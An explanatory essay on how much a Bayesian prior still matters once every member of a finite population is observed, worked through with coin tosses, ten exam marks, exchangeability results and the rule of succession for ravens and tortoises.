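# How much the choice of prior still matters when every member of a finite population has been observed exactly

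## Priors, posteriors and a population with nothing left to observe

In Bayesian inference, a person gives each hypothesis a probability, called the prior, and revises it by Bayes' rule after seeing data to get the posterior. Two people who see the same data can reach different posteriors because they began with different priors. The difference often shrinks as data accumulate, but a finite population, meaning a fixed list of N members with one value each, supplies no more data once someone has recorded every member. Any influence the prior still has at that point will remain. The size of that influence depends on what one wants to know, and for many questions one can calculate it with fairly simple arithmetic.

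### Bayes' rule on a coin

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* contains an example small enough to do by hand. A coin has either a 0.4 chance of landing heads or a 0.6 chance, and nobody knows which. The calculation needs one ingredient besides the prior, namely the likelihood: how probable each hypothesis makes the data. If the coin lands heads once, the likelihoods are simply 0.4 and 0.6. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

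posterior of H = (prior of H × likelihood under H) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

Suppose Flora gives the 0.4 coin a prior of 0.9, while Simon gives each coin 0.5. The first toss lands heads. Multiplying each prior by the probability of heads gives Flora 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so her posterior for the 0.4 coin is 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. Simon's products are 0.20 and 0.30, so his posterior for the same coin is 0.40. Both have moved towards the 0.6 coin, which is more likely to land heads, but their posteriors are still far apart.

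Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 coin by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. Six heads in ten tosses multiply the odds by 1.5², or 2.25. Sixty heads in a hundred multiply them by 1.5²⁰, or roughly 3,300.

| Data so far | Flora's probability for the 0.4 coin | Simon's probability for the 0.4 coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 |
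| 1 toss, 1 head | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 10 tosses, 6 heads | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 100 tosses, 60 heads | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

After ten tosses, the gap between the two probabilities has grown from 0.40 to 0.49. After a hundred, it is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

Now suppose the coin is lost after the tenth toss. Flora and Simon agree that it landed heads six times in ten, but they still disagree about the coin, and no further toss can settle the question. They also disagree about what an eleventh toss would have shown. The predictive distribution measures this second disagreement. It gives the probabilities of an unobserved value, given the observed ones, by averaging the predictions under each hypothesis, weighted by the posterior. For Flora, the chance of heads on the eleventh toss is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. For Simon, it is about 0.54. They disagree much less about the next toss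 than about the coin because the two possible coins do not behave very differently on any single toss.

### Ten marks

Let a finite population have ten members, with the values

37, 41, 44, 48, 50, 53, 56, 59, 64 and 68.

The members could be the only ten people who ever sat an exam before the board withdrew it, and the values could be their marks. The marks add up to 520, so their mean is 52. Their squared distances from 52 add up to 896. Dividing by 9, one less than the number of members, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 9.98.

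Before they see any marks, Flora and Simon each have a prior about the typical mark on this exam, meaning the average level of whatever process produces the marks, not the average of the ten marks on the list. Flora's prior is centred at 40 and Simon's at 60. They disagree seriously, since the centres are two standard deviations apart, and the actual marks average 52, which falls between them. A prior also has a width. Someone who thinks the typical mark is 40, give or take 2, will treat ten marks averaging 52 quite differently from someone who thinks it is 40, give or take 20.

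Then they get the whole list. Complete observation means that they know all N values without measurement error, so no candidate is missing and every mark is recorded correctly. The value here is the mark itself. If somebody wanted to know how well the ten candidates understood the subject, each mark would be only a rough measure of that, and the same list would leave ten quantities unknown.

We can know the marks exactly and still think they could have come out differently. The blog post *How does statistical analysis differ when analyzing the entire population* (2009) responds to someone who had every legal case of the relevant kind and wondered whether a p-value still meant anything. The post says it might, either because the cases may be a sample from a larger population that includes future cases, or because one can assume a probability model in which unrecorded factors helped decide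 each outcome. Mostly Harmless Econometrics' *A brief question about statistical significance* gives a similar answer to a similar reader, and adds that even in a finite population nobody sees what would have happened to the same people under other circumstances.

A commenter under the 2009 post admitted that it is awkward to imagine the fifty American states as a draw from a hypothetical population of states, but thought that anyone who estimates a regression ought to have a model of that general kind in mind. The idea is less awkward for exam marks. The candidate who scored 37 might have scored 45 on a better morning or with a different choice of questions.

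### Treating the members as exchangeable

To get from these ten marks to any others, Flora and Simon need a view of how the members relate to one another. The simplest is exchangeability, which means that relabelling the members would change none of a person's probabilities. Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the ‘Histogram Theorem’, and population inference*, states the same condition in terms of groups, so that beliefs about any subset of the members match beliefs about any other subset of the same size. For example, before the list arrives, the chance that candidates 1 and 2 both scored above 60 must equal the chance that candidates 6 and 9 did. Once the list has arrived, knowing who got which mark doesn't help to infer other marks, so sorting the marks from lowest to highest, as above, loses no information needed for that purpose.

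Exchangeable marks need not be independent. If Flora treated them as independent, she could learn nothing about the tenth mark from the other nine. This is why Fortini and Petrone, in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, treat the observations in a random sample as dependent in the observer's probabilities even when nothing physical connects them. One candidate's mark of 64 doesn't affect how the next candidate does, but it suggests that the typical mark may be higher than Flora thought, which bears on her guesses about everyone else.

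Fortini and Petrone also warn against reading exchangeability as a description of how the data came about. Their example is an urn that holds white and coloured balls in an unknown mixture. The mathematics of exchangeable draws is the same as if someone had picked the mixture at random from a prior before drawing any balls, but the mixture is actually fixed, and the prior represents what the observer knows about it. Flora's prior likewise represents her own information, good or bad, about the exam's typical mark. She centres it on 40 without claiming that the mark was drawn from a distribution around 40.

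A judgement of exchangeability can be unreasonable. The teaching text *Exchangeable beliefs* contrasts two cases in which someone wants to infer one unknown value from a hundred known ones. The order of the values matters a great deal for stock-exchange data, because those closest in time to the missing one are the most informative, but much less for prospecting data from Mars. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives a medical example. Responses to a drug from men and women of several ethnic groups at several doses are hardly exchangeable as a whole, but those within a single combination of dose, sex and ethnic group often are. If five of the ten candidates had private tutors and the other five had none, Flora and Simon would have to treat the two groups separately. We assume that they know of no such difference. Rougier sensibly regards exchangeability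 as a choice to ignore everything about a population except the values collected, which is sometimes convenient and sometimes also fair.

Suppose a person would judge the values exchangeable however long the sequence went on. By a theorem that goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, that person must treat the values as a random sample from some model with an unknown parameter, and must have a prior for the parameter. Bernardo stresses that the theorem proves a prior exists but doesn't specify which one. Flora and Simon can therefore both satisfy it with different priors.

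In Bernardo's treatment of the normal case, if the mean and variance of the values capture everything relevant in them, the model is the normal distribution, and its mean μ is the number on which the running average would settle if the sequence never ended. The exam board stopped the sequence at the tenth mark, when the running average was 52. The disagreement is about where that average would have settled if the marks had continued.

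### What remains to disagree about

The usual answer to a clash of priors assumes that there is always more to observe. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, so they face the objection that anything goes. One reply relies on theorems showing that, given certain starting conditions, two such people must be sure their opinions will merge as their shared evidence "accumulates indefinitely", in the words of *Bayesian Epistemology*. The same entry notes the worry that this may take too long. The problem with the ten marks is more basic, because the evidence stops at the tenth. Flora and Simon will never have more unless it comes from another source, such as a similar exam.

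Flora has seen every member of the population, so it would be very odd if a guess she made beforehand still affected what she ought to think about marks she can read off a list. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) makes the general point that uncertainty about a quantity comes from missing observations, so anyone who has observed a complete population can take the quantity as known. *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (2024) credits Roberts (1965) with a related observation, that any statement about a finite population's parameters is a prediction about its unobserved part. Suppose the mark of 68 were missing. The other nine add up to 452, so the mean of all ten is (452 + x)/10, where x is the missing mark, and Flora's uncertainty about the mean is her uncertainty about x divided by ten. Once she learns x, she knows the mean exactly.

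The two intuitions are compatible because the mean of the ten marks and μ depend on different observations. The mean depends only on the ten marks, which have all been observed. But μ is the average that an endless run of marks would have settled on, and the marks after the tenth will never be observed.

Flora and Simon must agree about these ten values, but they may still disagree about anything beyond them.

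This follows from the two steps of updating described in *Bayesian Epistemology*: setting the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they add to 1. Here each possibility pairs a typical mark with a complete list of ten marks. Before the data, Flora and Simon spread their probability over an enormous number of pairs. The true list rules out every pair that contains a different list, so both become certain of the same ten marks, provided that neither had already ruled them out. But many pairs contain the true list, with typical marks such as 45, 52 or 58, since any of these could have produced it. Scaling up these remaining pairs by a common factor leaves their proportions unchanged. The proportions depend on how probable the list is given each typical mark, which is the same for both people, and on their priors,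 which differ.

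## Step one: decide whether the question is about these members or about what produced them

Flora and Simon have seen the same ten marks but have different prior opinions about the typical mark. Whether that difference matters depends on the question. "How did people do on this exam?" might be about these ten people, in which case the answer is 52 and neither of them needs a prior. It might also be about the exam itself, in which case 52 is only evidence and their priors can still affect the answer.

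A population summary is a quantity you can compute from the N values alone, such as their mean. A statistician may also model the N values as draws from a probability distribution, called the generating process or superpopulation. The mean of that distribution, μ, is the process mean, which Flora and Simon have been calling the typical mark. In ordinary speech, "the average mark" can mean either the mean of the N values or the process mean, so it helps to write the question out in full.

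| Question | Target | Can one read the answer off the list? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the ten candidates average? | Population summary | Yes, 52 |
| How many of them scored 50 or more? | Population summary | Yes, 6 |
| Where would the average have settled if more and more people had sat the exam? | Process mean | No |
| What would an eleventh candidate have scored? | New member | No |
| What will the same ten people average on next year's exam? | New values, perhaps from a different process | No |

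An eleventh candidate's mark depends on both μ and the candidate, so it is harder to guess than μ. Next year's marks also depend on next year's exam paper, and the list contains no information about how papers differ from year to year.

### When the count is complete

In survey sampling the target is usually a fixed list, and sampling error comes from the members that the survey missed. O'Neill (2024), in *Unifying Design-Based and Model-Based Sampling Theory*, sets out the standard result. Suppose Flora had drawn n of the N marks at random and used their mean to estimate the mean of all N. The variance of her error would be

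(N − n)/N × S²/n

where S is the standard deviation of the N values, here 9.98. The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the typical size of her mistake. With nine of the ten marks it is 1.05. With all ten, the first factor is zero, and so is the error.

Andrew Gelman treats this as agreed in *What is a standard error?* (2023), provided that the goal is the population's own average or total. Berk and Freedman apply it in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2001) to the women living in a shelter for victims of domestic violence. If the aim is to plan for the current residents, the proportion who want restraining orders is a fact about them, and no statistical inference is necessary. But that proportion supports no conclusion about the women who will arrive next month or about any other shelter.

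A count can therefore be complete for one purpose and incomplete for another. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, argued that a national census has to be complete as an inventory of the people alive on a given date, but is only a sample when used for scientific generalisation or decisions, because the data come from the past and the inferences concern the future. Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, later called studies for these two purposes enumerative and analytic. An enumerative study estimates how many units on a list belong to some class, for instance to settle a fair price for an inventory. An analytic study helps people decide how to act on the process that will make future units, and his examples include tests of wheat varieties, drugs and manufacturing methods. Adding up exam marks to decide who passed is enumerative,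 while using them to decide whether the exam was too hard is analytic.

### One outcome of a process

Deming (1941) argued that even a "100 percent sample" of the articles a machine made last month is only a sample of what the machine would have produced if it had run again under the same conditions. On this view, seeing all ten marks doesn't reduce the error to zero. In O'Neill's notation, the population is the first N terms of an endless sequence, and the variance of the observed mean around μ is σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the process. This formula has no factor that becomes zero when n = N. If we substitute 9.98 for σ, the standard error of 52 as an estimate of μ is 9.98/√10, or about 3.2 marks.

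Gelman's 2023 example is a regression on all fifty American states. The coefficient of interest is only one standard error from zero, so it is not statistically significant by the usual convention. Although no state is missing, Gelman argues that the standard error can still have a meaning, because the analyst may want to use the regression to understand the same states in a different year. The target is then a larger population of state-years, from which the data cover a single year. Data from one year can't show how much things change between years, so the analyst has to make an assumption about that. An analyst who reports whatever standard error the software prints is also making one, that variation between years equals variation within them.

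A commenter under the post objected to calling these data a sample, because nobody picked the year at random and the word leads people to use formulas that require random selection. This seems right, though the objection is more to the formulas than to the choice of target.

Earlier, in a 2014 blog post, Gelman answered a reader who thought that imagining a random process behind the data already accounted for future cases. Gelman replied that variation among units within a year differs from variation within one unit from year to year. He and Gary King had estimated both with a multilevel model, which gives each its own term. He was pleased to have turned a "somewhat philosophical question" into a technical one about variances.

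The distinction can matter a lot in the exam example. The ten marks have a standard deviation of about 10, which comes from differences between people who sat the same paper. Suppose the paper's difficulty also shifts everyone's mark, with a standard deviation of 6 from year to year. The mean of 52 then has a standard error of √(3.2² + 6²), or 6.8 marks, as an estimate of the long-run average over many papers. Having ten thousand candidates sit the same paper would reduce the 3.2 to 0.1 but would not change the 6. Nobody could estimate the 6 from one year's marks.

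Rooijakkers and Fong (2026) meet the same limit in *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes*, which models events scattered over time or space, such as cases of a disease on a map. Each additional case on a map improves the estimate of where cases tend to fall, but a better estimate of the average number of cases per map requires more maps. With their noninformative prior, one map with 100 cases leaves a posterior standard deviation of 10 for the average count, and four maps averaging 100 would reduce it to 5. Even the figure of 10 depends on assuming that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

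There will be new data on the American states next year. In *Statistical Inference for Apparent Populations*, Berk, Western and Weiss (1995) considered a harder case, in which nobody could collect more data "even in principle". They noticed that sociologists often apply statistical inference to such datasets, which are not samples in the usual sense. They called the complete set of units in such a dataset an apparent population. The ten marks from a withdrawn exam are an example.

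Berk also co-wrote the 2001 paper with the shelter example, in which he and Freedman strongly criticize one way of treating such data. A researcher who can't name a real population behind the data may invent one, such as all the shelter residents whom the relevant social processes could have produced. Berk and Freedman object that this population has no existence of its own and that nobody drew the data from it at random. They write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". They also find the definition circular, since the population is whatever the data would be a random sample of.

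They support this with a simulation of probation officers. Suppose an officer cites a person for a violation with probability 0.50 if the previous person was cited, and 0.10 if not. In a hundred cases with 17 citations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.038 for the citation rate, but the correct figure is 0.058, about 50% larger. If the officer instead compares each case with one picked at random from the last four, the correct figure is 0.062. The correlation between neighbouring cases is then only about 0.12, so a researcher would probably not notice the problem.

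Only part of this applies to a Bayesian. Flora judges the ten candidates exchangeable without claiming that anyone drew them at random, so the complaint about random sampling doesn't apply to her. The probation example is still a problem, because the order of the cases matters there. Those cases are therefore not exchangeable, and a Bayesian who treated them as exchangeable would be overconfident for much the same reason. Broscheid and Gschwend (2003) reach a similar position in *Augäpfel, Murmeltiere und Bayes*, a German working paper on complete datasets. They concede that random sampling can't justify the usual methods and that independence is not safe to assume, but they think chance still affects such data, and they recommend superpopulations and Bayesian methods to deal with it.

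### Uncertainty as missing observations

De Finetti distrusted parameters for a different reason. He considered them "metaphysical", since nobody observes one, and held that people should give probabilities only to things they could observe. In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker turn this view into a procedure. They start with the n observed values and a predictive distribution for the next one. They draw a value from it, add the value to the data as if it were real, update the predictive distribution, and draw again. After a long run, they compute the mean, or another quantity of interest, from the real and simulated values together. They repeat this many times, starting each time from the n real values, and the spread of the results is the uncertainty about the quantity.

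A theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949 implies that this gives exactly the ordinary posterior when the predictive distributions come from a prior and a likelihood in the usual way and the runs are endless. Fong, Holmes and Walker check this on ten values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, using a normal prior for the mean centred on 0, also with standard deviation 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior for the mean centred on 1.84 with a standard deviation of 0.30. They then repeatedly simulate a thousand further values. Each run settles on a different mean, and the distribution of these means is very close to that posterior.

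With a finite population, the simulation stops at the last member. The mean of the ten marks needs no simulation because all ten have been observed. For the mean of a larger group that includes the ten, O'Neill's formula gives an intermediate standard error, again using 9.98 for σ.

| Members in the target | Marks still missing | Standard error of 52 as an estimate of their mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
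| 11 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 90 | 3.0 |
| Endless | Endless | 3.2 |

On this view, the survey statistician who reports no error and the engineer who reports 3.2 agree on the mathematics but stop the sequence in different places.

A fair amount of new methodology now builds on this idea. *Variational predictive resampling* (Battaglia, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simulated values must far outnumber the real ones for the result to describe the parameter. The row for twenty members shows why, since half of those marks are already fixed.

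Yung, Lee and Fong (2025), in *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes*, trace the approach back to de Finetti's work of 1937 and see an advantage in not having to specify a prior or a likelihood. But the approach still needs a rule for predicting new values. The simplest, the Bayesian bootstrap, draws each new value from those already in the dataset. Yung and colleagues tried it on seven values from a distribution whose 95th percentile was 10.8. Most of the posterior for that percentile landed on a single observed value near 10, because the method can't generate anything outside the range of the data. Applied to the exam, it would rule out any eleventh mark not among the first ten, such as 70 or 51, which is a strong assumption to make from ten marks. Flora and Simon could disagree about a rule for predicting the next mark just as easily as about a prior.

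### When there can be no eleventh mark

The board has withdrawn the exam, so there will never be more than ten marks, and it is unclear what μ is the mean of. O'Neill, like Bernardo, defines it through an infinite sequence of values. Calling the other values "missing" doesn't help much, because it suggests that they exist somewhere. The best one can do is read μ as a claim about what would have happened. People often make such claims, for instance that a drug would have helped a patient who never took it. To make this one, Flora has to be able to say what would have happened, and to whom.

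De Finetti's theorem helps Flora only if she would judge the values exchangeable however long the sequence went on. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) repeats a small counterexample by the statistician Persi Diaconis in which the sequence can't go on. Put in terms of an exam, two candidates compete for one pass, and each is equally likely to get it. Relabelling them changes nothing, so they are exchangeable. Suppose there were an unknown pass rate p with a prior, and the two results were independent given p. The probability that both pass would be the average of p² over the prior, and the probability that both fail would be the average of (1 − p)². Exactly one candidate passes, so both averages must be zero. The first requires p to be 0 and the second requires p to be 1, so no prior satisfies both.

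The formula works if we allow negative probabilities. *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* (2014) gives a solution for this case, with weights of 9/8 on each of p = 1/3 and p = 2/3, and −5/8 on each of p = 0 and p = 1. The weights add up to 1 and give the right answers, but a degree of belief can't be negative, so the solution can't serve as a prior.

Negative correlation is a general symptom of the problem. Kerns and Székely (2006) show that values which are random draws given a shared parameter can never be negatively correlated. Suppose the exam board rescales every set of ten marks to average exactly 52. A high mark for one candidate then means a lower average for the other nine, and the correlation between any two marks is −1/9. The sequence can't be extended to an eleventh exchangeable mark with the same correlations, because the variance of the sum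 would be 11σ² − 110σ²/9, which is negative. Flora and Simon therefore have no process mean to argue about, because the board chose the 52.

Any finite exchangeable set of values can be described exactly without μ, as draws from an urn. The urn holds N balls, each with a value written on it, and Flora has a prior over what those values are. Someone then draws every ball without replacement. Flora now knows what the urn held, so her prior has nothing left to influence. If the ten marks were all that Flora was willing to think about, the survey statistician would be right about everything.

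If Flora is willing to treat her ten marks as the first ten in a longer run of M exchangeable marks, using a parameter becomes approximately legitimate. Diaconis and David Freedman proved this in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) by comparing draws with and without replacement from an urn holding the M marks. Draws with replacement are independent given the contents of the urn, as a model with a parameter requires. The two ways of drawing differ only when the same ball comes up twice. Ten draws contain 45 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/M, so the chance of any match is at most 45/M. The total variation distance between Flora's probabilities for the ten marks and those of some model with a parameter and a prior is therefore also at most 45/M. This distance is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any one event.

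For M = 100 the limit is 0.45, for 1,000 it is 0.045, and for 10,000 it is 0.0045. For M = 10 it is greater than 1, so it is useless. If each result is a pass or a fail, a second bound in the same paper lowers the limit to 20/M. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) concludes more generally that the approximation improves the further one can extend the sequence.

The longer run can be hypothetical, provided Flora would have treated it as exchangeable. If she can picture a thousand candidates like these sitting the same paper, and their order and identity would not matter to her, she can use μ with an error of at most 0.045 in any probability about the ten marks. If she has no idea who the other 990 would have been, μ is a modelling convenience, and she ought to describe it as one.

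If she only wants to predict an eleventh candidate's mark, she doesn't need μ. Rougier proves what he calls the Histogram Theorem from finite exchangeability, with no superpopulation and no parameters. She can sort the ten marks into four bands, with one mark below 40, three in the 40s, four in the 50s and two at 60 or more. Adding one to each count and dividing by the new total of 14 gives probabilities of 0.14, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.21 that the eleventh mark falls in each band.

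To check how far she can trust her approximate probabilities, Flora considers the four histograms she could get by adding one mark to the list, and asks how probable she would have thought each one before seeing any data. If the most probable was at most 20 per cent more probable than the least, none of her approximate probabilities is off by more than 0.1. If she had been almost certain that the typical mark was 40, she would fail this test and have to work out her predictions from her actual prior.

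### Choosing the target

You can choose between the targets by asking whether a second complete record, from ten other people who sat the same exam, could change your answer. If it couldn't, the question is about these members, and the population summary needs no margin of error. If it could, the question is about the process or about new members, and you also need to say what kind of repetition you have in mind, such as other candidates on the same paper, the same candidates on another morning, or another year's paper. In the example above, the standard error was 3.2 marks for other candidates on the same paper and 6.8 for the average over many years' papers. Gelman calls this choice the "generalization of interest" and thinks the appropriate standard error depends on it as well as on the data.

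The decision at hand usually determines which kind of question to ask. A board issuing certificates to ten people needs their marks, while a board planning a new exam of the same difficulty needs μ and probably the variation between papers too. If nobody can describe a repetition that would bear on the decision, Berk and Freedman's criticism applies in full and it is better to stay with the list.

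The clearest sign of a wrong choice is an error bar on a plain count. Six of the ten candidates scored 50 or more. Someone who writes "60 per cent, plus or minus 15 points" has applied the usual formula for a proportion and is describing some larger group, perhaps without noticing. The opposite mistake is to set next year's pass mark at 52 as though the typical mark were known exactly. A Bayesian can also go wrong by using a prior to describe the list. If Simon gives the average of the ten marks as 53 because he had expected 60, he has estimated μ when the question was about the ten marks.

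## Step two: for the population's own totals and averages, check that the prior has dropped out

Simon can avoid that last mistake by separating the marks he has seen from the marks he hasn't. If he has seen n of the N marks, then

mean of all N marks = (n/N) × (mean of the marks seen) + (1 − n/N) × (mean of the marks unseen)

This is arithmetic, so it holds whatever Simon believes. He can calculate the first term from the list, so his prior affects only the second, where he still has to predict. When n = N, the factor 1 − n/N is zero and he has nothing left to predict.

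William Ericson's *Subjective Bayesian Models in Sampling Finite Populations* (1969) built a Bayesian theory of surveys on this idea, using an exchangeable prior on the whole list of N values. Banerjee's *Finite Population Survey Sampling* (2023) gives a modern version for normally distributed values, in which the posterior mean has exactly the two terms above. If the prior is very wide, the standard error is the one O'Neill gives for surveys.

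Chan-Golston, Banerjee and Handcock (2019) state in *Bayesian Inference for Finite Populations Under Spatial Process Settings* that, in a census, the posterior expectation of any weighted sum of the population's values, such as a total or a mean, is the weighted sum itself. Their model, applied to nitrate in the groundwater of California's Central Valley, lets nearby wells have similar levels, so the result doesn't depend on treating the members as exchangeable. It doesn't depend on the normal distribution either, since someone who knows every mark also knows the highest mark and the number of marks above 50.

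If the list is incomplete, Simon also has to consider why some marks are missing. Banerjee's formula assumes that the chance of seeing a mark doesn't depend on the mark. If the board releases the best results first, Simon's predictions for the rest will tend to be too high. With a complete list, neither this problem nor the prior affects the total or average, because no marks are missing.

### How the gap closes

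Suppose Flora's prior for the typical mark is centred on 40 and Simon's on 60, each with a standard deviation of 5, and let σ be 10. Under a normal model, each prior then has the same weight as four marks at its centre, since 10²/5² = 4 (step three explains why).

Suppose again that the mark of 68 is missing. The other nine add to 452, so Flora predicts (4 × 40 + 452)/13 = 47.1 for the missing mark and Simon predicts (4 × 60 + 452)/13 = 53.2. Their estimates of the mean of all ten are (452 + 47.1)/10 = 49.9 and (452 + 53.2)/10 = 50.5. Both are too low because the missing mark is the highest, but they differ by only 0.6.

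| Marks seen | Gap between their predictions for an unseen mark | Share of marks unseen | Gap between their estimates of the mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | None unseen | 0 | 0 |

Between the fifth mark and the ninth, the gap between their predictions falls by less than a third, while the unseen share falls by four fifths. So they come to agree about the mean mainly because there are fewer marks left to predict. Seeing the marks has changed their minds much less than a reader would infer from the last column.

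If marks can only run from 0 to 100, we can limit the disagreement without knowing anything about the priors. If nine marks add up to 452, the mean of all ten must be between 45.2 and 55.2, whatever the prior. After n of N marks have been observed, this range is 100 × (1 − n/N) marks wide, so for ten marks its width is 50 after five and zero after all ten.

### Ten ravens

One member can't change an average much, but it can completely change the answer to some other questions about the list, such as whether all ten ravens on an island are black. Suppose an observer tags each raven after noting its colour, so as not to count any twice. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, uses tagged ravens to show how such a problem, like drawing from an urn without replacement, differs from repeated trials that could go on for ever.

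Every raven so far has been black. The table gives the probability that all ten are black under three different priors.

| Prior | Before any sighting | After 5 | After 9 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every number of black ravens from 0 to 10 is equally likely | 0.091 | 0.545 | 0.909 | 1 |
| Fair coins: each raven is black with probability 0.5, independently of the others | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 1 |
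| Extra mass: 1/4 on "all", 1/4 on "none", and the other half spread evenly over the eleven counts | 0.295 | 0.886 | 0.985 | 1 |

All of these numbers come from one short formula. If all ten ravens are black then the first n are too, so

P(all ten black, given that the first n are) = P(all ten black) ÷ P(first n black)

where both probabilities on the right are prior probabilities. Under the uniform prior, the probability that all ten are black is 1/11. That prior also makes every count from 0 to n equally likely among any n of the ravens, so the first n are all black with probability 1/(n + 1). Dividing gives (n + 1)/(N + 1), which is 6/11 after five sightings. For the coins, the calculation after five sightings is 1/1024 ÷ 1/32 = 1/32. With the extra mass, the prior probability of "all" is 1/4 + 1/22, the probability that the first five are black is 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3, and the ratio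 is 0.886.

When n = 10, we are dividing a number by itself, so the answer is 1 for any prior that gave "all black" some chance.

The person with the coin prior treats the ravens as independent, so after seeing nine black ravens she still thinks the probability that the tenth is black is 0.5. Once she sees it, she is certain. She then agrees with everyone else, even though she never generalised from experience.

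### Broad's rule and its successors

Writers on probability usually credit the formula (n + 1)/(N + 1) to the philosopher C. D. Broad, who published it in 1918, but Zabell traces the underlying calculation to Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier in 1799. The formula has an awkward consequence for large populations. If someone has seen 100 of 1,000 ravens, and all were black, it gives a probability of only 101/1001, or about 0.10, that the whole population is black, even though the same prior gives a probability of 101/102, or about 0.99, that the next raven is black.

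The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys thought Broad's result "preposterous", since it meant that we could never be reasonably sure that apple trees always bear apples. As Etz and Wagenmakers recount in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), Jeffreys recalled that the result started his work on induction with Dorothy Wrinch. Zabell finds it less surprising. With 1,000 ravens, a uniform prior over the counts, though it looks neutral, gives "all black" a probability of 1/1001 before anyone has seen a raven, and a hypothesis that starts so low needs a lot of evidence.

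One can accept the low probabilities, as Augustus De Morgan did in 1838 when he argued that no finite experience makes it probable that the future will match the past for all time. Low probabilities are easier to accept for an endless future than for the 900 ravens still to come.

Wrinch and Jeffreys instead changed the prior, giving the general law a positive probability that does not shrink as the population grows. Jeffreys later distinguished two cases. Either some general rule makes every member alike, or no such rule exists and the extreme counts are as probable as the others. Giving each case half the probability produces the "extra mass" prior in the table. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) objects that "all black" then appears on both sides of the comparison, which confuses the issue. The objection seems fair if the aim is to test whether all the ravens are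 black, but it doesn't change the table's arithmetic.

The same paper gives a formula that shows why these priors can disagree for so long. Let k be the prior probability of "all black" and also of "none black", and spread the rest evenly over the counts in between. After n black ravens, the odds that all N are black are

k/(1 − 2k) × (N − 1)(n + 1)/(N − n)

The prior appears only in k/(1 − 2k), which is 0.11 for the uniform prior, where k is 1/11, and 0.72 for the prior with extra mass, where k is 0.295. The rest of the formula depends on the counts, and for ten ravens it rises from 2 after one sighting to 90 after nine. The second person's odds are therefore 6.5 times the first's throughout these nine sightings. After the ninth, the second person's odds are 65 to 1 and the first's are 10 to 1. With the tenth raven, N − n becomes zero and the odds become infinite for both people, so the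 factor of 6.5 no longer matters.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed something similar in 1932, but for an infinite population. If a law has prior probability k, and all other proportions are equally likely, its probability after n confirming cases and no exceptions is (n + 1)k/(nk + 1). With k = 1/2 this is (n + 1)/(n + 2). *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* points out that Laplace's older rule gives the same probability merely that the next case will confirm the law, so Haldane's prior is much more favourable to general laws.

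For the ravens, Haldane's formula gives 0.857 after five, 0.909 after nine and 0.917 after ten. The result doesn't reach 1 because his law also covers an eleventh raven, a twelfth and so on. Reporting 0.917 for the ten ravens on the island is the same mistake Simon made with his 53.

There can be scientific grounds for giving one value extra prior weight. Haldane's example was the plant *Primula sinensis*, which has twelve pairs of chromosomes. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in about 11 cases out of 12, in which case their recombination rate is exactly one half. If they share a chromosome, the rate can be anything from 0 to one half. Haldane could therefore put a prior probability of 11/12 on a rate of one half. In his example, 160 recombinations in 400 seedlings reduce that probability to 0.028.

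Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *Natural Induction*, put half the prior on "all" and spread the other half over the remaining counts, with more on those near either end than on those in the middle. For ten ravens, this gives "all" a probability of 0.922 after five observations and 0.989 after nine. In their example, a zoologist in the Galápagos asked Bernardo how probable it was that all the tortoises on a small island had the same unusual shell. The zoologist had marked 55, all with that shell, and thought the island held between 150 and 250.

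Bernardo's answer at the time was between 0.986 and 0.989, from a prior that put half its probability on "all" and spread the other half uniformly. The 2009 prior gives 0.960 to 0.970, and Broad's rule would have given 0.22 to 0.37. The data are the same in each case, so the choice of prior alone can take the zoologist from "probably not" to "almost certainly".

In a comment on the paper, Girón and Moreno argued that when answers are this sensitive to the prior, one should report them for a whole class of priors. Their own class, which treats the tortoise population as large, gives probabilities from 0.586 to 0.869 for "all", but about 0.998 for the next tortoise under every prior in the class. Another commentator, Brunero Liseo, would give "all" its own prior probability where it differs in kind from "nearly all", as with the complete absence of a genetic mutation.

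Dennis Lindley noticed that the paper treats N as fixed although the zoologist had only estimated it. If the zoologist keeps marking tortoises until no unmarked ones turn up, he may have seen them all, but he can't be certain that they all have the unusual shell unless he is certain that he hasn't missed any. The same goes for a list of exam marks if the board is unsure how many people sat the exam.

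### When the prior has ruled out the truth

The formula for the ravens works only if its denominator is positive. Suppose Flora was certain from the start that at least one of the ten ravens was white. After seeing nine black ravens, she is certain that the tenth is white. If it is black, she has seen something to which she gave probability zero. The formula then becomes zero divided by zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't define a posterior.

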